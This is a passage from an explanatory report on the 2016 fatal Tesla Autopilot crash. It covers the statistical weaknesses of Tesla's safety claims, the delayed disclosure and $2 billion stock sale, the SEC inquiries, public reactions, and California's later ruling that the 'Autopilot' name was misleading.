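Philip Koopman, a software safety engineer, made a similar calculation in *How Safe Is Tesla Autopilot* (2016) and found that the data supported only a claim of at least 27.4 million miles per death. His figure is higher than 23 million because he put all of the 5 percent chance of error at the lower end. He stressed that the data could not yet support a stronger claim, which did not mean that Autopilot was less than a third as safe as a human driver. With one death on record, Tesla would have needed 446 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that Autopilot matched the US average. That calculation assumed the software stayed much the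 same, but Tesla kept updating it.

More miles would not have fixed the comparison, because the two figures measured different things:

- **Roads.** Tesla recommended Autopilot mainly for highways, while the national figure covers every kind of road. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, puts the difference in death rates between the most dangerous roads, commonly state highways, and the safest, commonly interstates, at a factor of about five or more.
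- **Cars and drivers.** The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla touts Autopilot’s safety record, though experts allege data shenanigans* (2018) noted that Tesla owners had higher incomes and much newer cars than average. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, added that Teslas protected their occupants better than most cars. In Stanford CIS's *Tesla’s Dubious Claims About Autopilot’s Safety Record*, he called such comparisons "ludicrous on their face".
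- **Victims.** The national figure counts everyone who dies on the road, including pedestrians and motorcyclists. The Truth About Cars' *Musk's Math* (2016), which summarized an analysis by the journalist David Noland, reported that car occupants were only 36 percent of them.
- **Human help.** Autopilot's record leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented by taking over, so it makes the software look safer than it would be without them. As Hackaday's *Self Driving Cars Are Not Yet Safe* (2016) pointed out, nobody outside Tesla knew how often that happened.

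*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) gives an idea of how much the type of road matters. It examined the crash rates that Tesla published for July 2018 to March 2021. Teslas on Autopilot had a 43 percent lower crash rate than those driven manually with their safety features on. But 93 percent of Autopilot miles, compared with 30 percent of manual miles, were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways. In a large study of ordinary drivers, crashes were about twice as common per mile off the freeway as on it.

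On those figures, the difference in roads would make Autopilot's crash rate about 37 percent lower even if the system had no effect on safety. After adjusting for road type, Goodall found a crash rate only 10 percent lower. His data cover later versions of Autopilot and count crashes rather than deaths, so the 10 percent can't be applied to Brown's car. But the same bias affected Tesla's 2016 comparison. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo, tried to avoid this bias by calculating separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets.

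### The "statistically significant" gain

Tesla ended its defense of Autopilot by calling the data "unequivocal". It wrote that the system, used with driver oversight, was safer than "purely manual driving" by a statistically significant margin. Tesla published no crash counts, mileage or significance test to support this claim, and the 130-million-mile figure could not support it either.

In January 2017, NHTSA reported that airbag crashes per mile had fallen by almost 40 percent in Teslas after the installation of Autosteer. But NHTSA counted all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before. In 2018, after Tesla had cited the result in defense of Autopilot, the agency said that its investigation had not assessed the technology's effectiveness, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Sorry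 Elon Musk, There's No Clear Evidence Autopilot Saves Lives*. Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistical consultancy, rejected the finding in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

### Half a million lives

Musk took the mileage comparison further in an email to Fortune in early July 2016. He wrote that, of the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year, "approximately half a million people would have been saved" if Autopilot had been universally available. He told the magazine to "do the bloody math".

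He did not show his calculation, but his answer follows from Tesla's figures. If the world has one death every 60 million miles and Autopilot has one every 130 million, then switching every mile to Autopilot would cut deaths to 46 percent of their present number (60/130). One million deaths would become about 460,000, or 540,000 fewer.

This assumes that Autopilot could do all the world's driving, including on city streets where Tesla forbade Autosteer in its manual. It also relies on a rate calculated from one death. The same calculation would change one million deaths a year to about 2.6 million at the low end of the 95 percent interval (one death per 23 million miles) and to about 12,000 at the high end.

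## Why did the public learn of it 54 days later, and how did people react?

The public learned 54 days after the crash that Autopilot had been on. Musk sent his email about saving half a million lives while arguing with Fortune over whether Tesla should have told investors about Brown's death before selling about $2 billion of stock in May.

The crash itself was public. A local police brief, which Electrek later quoted, named Brown, identified his car as a 2015 Tesla Model S and described how it went under the trailer. The brief overstated his age by five years and put the crash almost an hour too early. It did not mention Autopilot, so readers had no reason to think this was anything other than an ordinary collision with a turning truck.

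### From the crash to the blog post

In a July 6 reply to Fortune, Tesla gave the dates it notified NHTSA, inspected the car and finished reviewing the logs. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to investors, gives the signing and closing dates of the stock sale. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) gives the date the agency opened its preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation.

| Date in 2016 | Days after the crash | Event |
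|---|---|---|
| May 10 | 3 | Tesla files its quarterly report, which warns of product-liability claims |
| May 16 | 9 | Tesla tells NHTSA about the death |
| May 18 | 11 | A Tesla investigator inspects the car and retrieves its full logs; Tesla announces the stock sale |
| May 19 | 12 | Tesla and Musk sign the agreement to sell the stock |
| May 25 | 18 | The sale closes |
| Last week of May | About 20 | Tesla finishes reviewing the logs |
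| June 28 | 52 | NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation |
| June 29 | 53 | Tesla learns of the evaluation |
| June 30 | 54 | NHTSA announces the evaluation; Tesla publishes "A Tragic Loss" |

The damaged car could not send its data to Tesla. A spokeswoman said the company heard about the crash from local authorities "shortly thereafter", according to Fortune's *Tesla Confirms It Knew About Fatal Crash Before $2 Billion Stock Offering*. She did not give a date, so it is unclear whether Tesla knew about the crash when it filed its quarterly report on May 10.

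In "A Tragic Loss", Tesla wrote that it had informed NHTSA of the crash "immediately after it occurred". This was wrong, because Tesla took nine days. The spokeswoman said that Tesla did not have to report the death until its third quarter, so the notice was still well ahead of the legal deadline. Gandel (2016), in *SEC Is Reportedly Investigating Tesla for Not Disclosing Autopilot Death*, dated the notice to May 10, probably by confusing it with the quarterly report.

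Tesla said it used the May 16 notice to tell NHTSA about a death in one of its vehicles, and that it sent more details over the following weeks. It did not say when it told the agency that Autopilot had been on.

Tesla said it kept silent in May because it had not finished investigating. That doesn't explain its silence in June, since the company completed its review in the last week of May and then said nothing in public for about a month, until the day after it learned of NHTSA's evaluation. Tesla also said that no automaker finds it necessary "to share the details of every accident".

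NHTSA also said nothing publicly for 45 days after Tesla notified it. In *Elon Musk Says Autopilot Death ‘Not Material’ to Tesla Shareholders*, Loomis and Task (2016) criticized the agency for withholding news that drivers might have wanted. The NTSB learned of the circumstances only through NHTSA's investigation.

### The stock sale

Tesla needed money to speed up production of the Model 3, its planned cheaper sedan. According to Tesla's *Prospectus Supplement* (2016), the company and Musk offered 9.3 million shares at $215 each, or $2 billion, of which Musk's shares made up about $593 million. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 1.4 million shares from Tesla, which raised the total to $2.3 billion and left the company with about $1.7 billion after costs.

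Korosec (2016), in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Is Sticking With Autopilot*, wrote that Musk himself had sold $2 billion of shares, more than three times the real figure. Musk was exercising options, due to expire that December, to buy 5.5 million shares. He sold 2.8 million of the shares and put the net proceeds toward the resulting tax bill. After giving 1.2 million shares to charity, he owned about 1.5 million more than before. That makes it unlikely that he was trying to sell before bad news came out, but it has little bearing on what the buyers should have known.

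In the prospectus, Tesla listed "autopilot options" among its improvements to the Model S. It referred investors to its quarterly report of May 10 for many of the risks. Neither document mentioned the crash.

### The dispute over material information

Companies selling stock must disclose material information, facts that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The law has no fixed list of such facts. *Why is the SEC Investigating Tesla Motors?* (2016), an analysis by the law firm Farrell Fritz, explains that a fact is material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to that investor.

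Carol Loomis, a former editor-at-large at Fortune, thought Brown's death clearly met this standard. In the July 5 article, she and Task wrote that Tesla had vigorously marketed Autopilot as safe, then sold stock without disclosing that a man had died using the system. Musk replied by email that the death "is not material to the value of Tesla". After the article was published, he called it "BS" on Twitter.

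Fortune (2016) argued in a second article that Tesla had already contradicted Musk in its May 10 report. The company had warned there that it might face claims over "misuse or failures of new technologies that we are pioneering, including autopilot", and that such a claim "would have material adverse effect on our brand, business, prospects and operating results". Fortune took this to mean that even a single fatal Autopilot crash would be material.

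Tesla answered on July 6 in a blog post titled "Misfortune" (Newcomb, 2016, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Fires Back Against 'BS' Reports After Autopilot Crash*). Fortune printed the full text. Tesla wrote that the warning was boilerplate about lawsuits and that nobody had brought a claim over the Florida crash.

Tesla was right that the warning concerned product-liability claims, not crashes. But a fatal crash can obviously lead to such a claim, and Tesla had no outside insurance to pay for one. By July 11, Brown's family had hired a personal injury firm to investigate the crash. An investor who read the warning in May would also have taken it to describe a future possibility, although a driver had already died with Autopilot on.

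Tesla also argued that it had known too little. This is convincing for the May 10 report, which it filed eight days before its investigator reached the car. It is less convincing for the stock sale, since Tesla signed the agreement the day after the investigator retrieved the logs and closed the sale around the time it finished reviewing them. Farrell Fritz inferred that Tesla didn't learn Autopilot was on until after it filed the prospectus. Tesla's timeline is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because someone could have found that in the logs long before the full review was finished.

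Tesla complained that Fortune never asked what the company knew and when, but Fortune's editors wrote that they had contacted both Tesla and Musk to find out.

Tesla also argued that the death changed nothing it had said about Autopilot. It wrote that customers had driven more than 100 million miles on the system without a confirmed death, that a collision was "a statistical inevitability", and that there was no evidence of a malfunction. But Peter Henning, a law professor at Wayne State University, told Fortune that the issue was "more about the circumstances of the crash", which called into question a technology important to Tesla's future. On that view, investors might be as worried by a system that worked as designed but did not brake for a truck across the road as by one that malfunctioned.

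Finally, Tesla pointed to its share price. On Friday, July 1, the first trading day after the announcement, the stock fell from $212 to a low of $206, then recovered and closed above $216. "The market apparently understands this," the spokeswoman said.

John Coffee, a securities law expert at Columbia University, told Fortune that the rise in Tesla's stock did not prove the death immaterial. He said that Musk's influence as a large shareholder made the stock's movements a poor guide, and that the death had changed how the public and insurers saw self-driving cars. His point about Musk is open to doubt, because the shares could clearly react to unwelcome news. According to Farrell Fritz, they fell about 10 percent on June 22 on news of Tesla's bid for SolarCity, a solar company in which Musk was also a major shareholder.

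Tesla's July 1 share price is reasonable evidence that investors did not think the crash had reduced the company's value. But by then they had Tesla's defense of Autopilot along with the news, and they knew that NHTSA had opened only a preliminary evaluation. Investors who bought shares in May had none of this information. Henning thought Tesla probably should have told them, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expects disclosure when the question is close.

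His argument is strongest if someone at Tesla knew by May 19 that Autopilot had been on. If nobody did, Tesla would have been disclosing a fatal crash of unknown cause, which carmakers do not normally report to investors.

Tesla's bid for SolarCity in June raised a similar problem. Tesla had finished reviewing the logs by then, so it could no longer say its data was incomplete. Fortune reported that the company did not mention the crash on its investor conference call about the deal. The harm was probably smaller than it could have been in the stock sale, because shareholders had not yet voted on the deal when the news came out.

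### The SEC inquiry

On July 11, the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was examining whether Tesla and Musk had broken securities laws by not disclosing the crash. The SEC declined to comment, and Tesla told CNBC that the agency had not contacted it, according to Gandel. The SEC does not appear to have announced any outcome.

A different SEC investigation of Tesla did end without action, and the two are easy to confuse because both involved the May stock sale. Records obtained by the research firm Probes Reporter and described by Gizmodo Australia show that the SEC was looking into Tesla's statements about the Model 3. The agency also wanted to know who had been involved in a Goldman Sachs analyst's report on Tesla, which came out just hours before the sale. Goldman was one of the banks running it.

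The SEC issued its subpoena in that case on June 15, 2016, two weeks before the crash became national news. Staff closed the case the following May, with the standard caution that this did not exonerate Tesla. The SEC withheld other records "on law enforcement grounds", which Probes Reporter suggested could mean at least one more investigation was still open. The records do not show whether any such investigation concerned the crash.

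### The first reactions

Many news organizations reported the death as the first in a self-driving car, including DW in *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) and The Drive in *Tesla Responds to First Known Self-Driving Car Death*. But Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which required the driver to watch the road throughout. DW's article also overstated the system's safeguards, saying that Autopilot would not engage unless the driver's hands stayed on the wheel.

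Wall Street reacted more calmly. Tesla's shares fell as much as 3 percent in after-hours trading on June 30. The next morning Joseph Spak, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, called the crash more of a "headline risk" than a real one. He wrote that no autonomous vehicle would ever be perfect and that "we don't think much has changed", according to Fortune's *Tesla Shares Aren’t Slipping as Bad as Expected After Autopilot Fatality* (2016).

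Teslarati, a news site for Tesla enthusiasts, said Brown had been a notable member of the Tesla community and largely excused the car. It called the crash one of the "corner cases" that make autonomous driving hard to program, and wrote that death or serious injury seemed inevitable even with the driver in full control. But investigators later took measurements on US 27A and found that an attentive driver would have had time to stop.

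Senator John Thune wrote to Musk with questions about the crash. In the letter, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology*, he repeated Tesla's explanation about the white trailer and the bright sky, but added that it was still unclear whether the technology had performed as intended. NHTSA's investigation also grew, from 25,000 Model S sedans at first to 43,781 cars, including the Model X, in the agency's closing summary.

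### Consumer Reports asks for a new name

On July 14, Consumer Reports (2016), a nonprofit product tester that owned three Teslas, made the most specific demands. It called on Tesla to disable automatic steering until the software could confirm that the driver's hands stayed on the wheel, and to stop calling the system Autopilot. Laura MacCleery, its vice president of consumer policy, said that the name gave owners "a false sense of security" and that consumers should never be "guinea pigs" for unfinished safety software. She also wanted NHTSA to require independent testing and set mandatory standards.

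Tesla replied that it made decisions "on the basis of real-world data, not speculation by media", and again cited one death in 130 million miles. A spokeswoman said the company had no plans to change the Autopilot name, according to Claims Journal's *Consumer Reports Thinks Tesla Should Drop Autopilot Name* (2016).

Requiring constant contact with the wheel would have changed Brown's last trip more than renaming Autopilot would. He could not have driven hands-free for most of it, though the requirement would not necessarily have made him watch the road. Brown had published videos of Autopilot's failures, so he did not think it could handle everything. MacCleery's argument about the name applies better to owners who knew less about the system.

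### Tesla keeps Autopilot and tightens the warnings

Musk had already decided against disabling Autopilot. Korosec reported on July 12 that Musk had told the Wall Street Journal that Tesla would instead publish a blog post explaining how the system worked. Better explanations might have helped drivers who misunderstood the instructions, but Brown understood them and had said in a video that he drove hands-free anyway.

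Tesla's September 2016 software update added new limits on hands-off driving, along with other features that Musk said would likely have prevented a fatality, according to Fortune (2017). One limit locked drivers out of Autosteer after repeated warnings. Six warnings reached the first chime on Brown's last trip, so a strict enough lockout could have switched off Autosteer before he reached the truck. It is unknown whether he would then have paid more attention.

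Consumer Reports found the updated system better but still objected to it. A driver could go hands-free for about a minute, and longer on highways, and Tesla still called it Autopilot. Tesla also still labeled it a "beta", although Musk had said that it wasn't really one and that the label was meant to make people less comfortable about turning the system on. If so, Tesla was trying to counter the overconfidence that critics blamed on the name Autopilot.

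### The end of the name

On January 19, 2017, the day NHTSA closed its investigation, MPR News (2017) reported that the agency would criticize Tesla for confusing customers with the name "Autopilot". Its source, an unnamed person briefed on the matter, also said there would be no recall or fine. Tesla kept using the name for nine more years.

California eventually forced a change. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over marketing that dated from May 2021. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that the term "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law.

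The DMV adopted that finding in December 2025 and gave Tesla 60 days to act or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer license. On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the term to market its cars in California (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The DMV's objection was much the same as MacCleery's, but the case concerned advertising that began five years after Brown's death, so it does not show that the name misled buyers in 2016.

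According to InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot*, Tesla had by then stopped including Autosteer with new cars, which effectively ended the Autopilot name. InsideEVs thought the California ruling was at least part of the reason. But the ruling was about marketing and did not require Tesla to remove the steering function, so the company may have had other reasons too.
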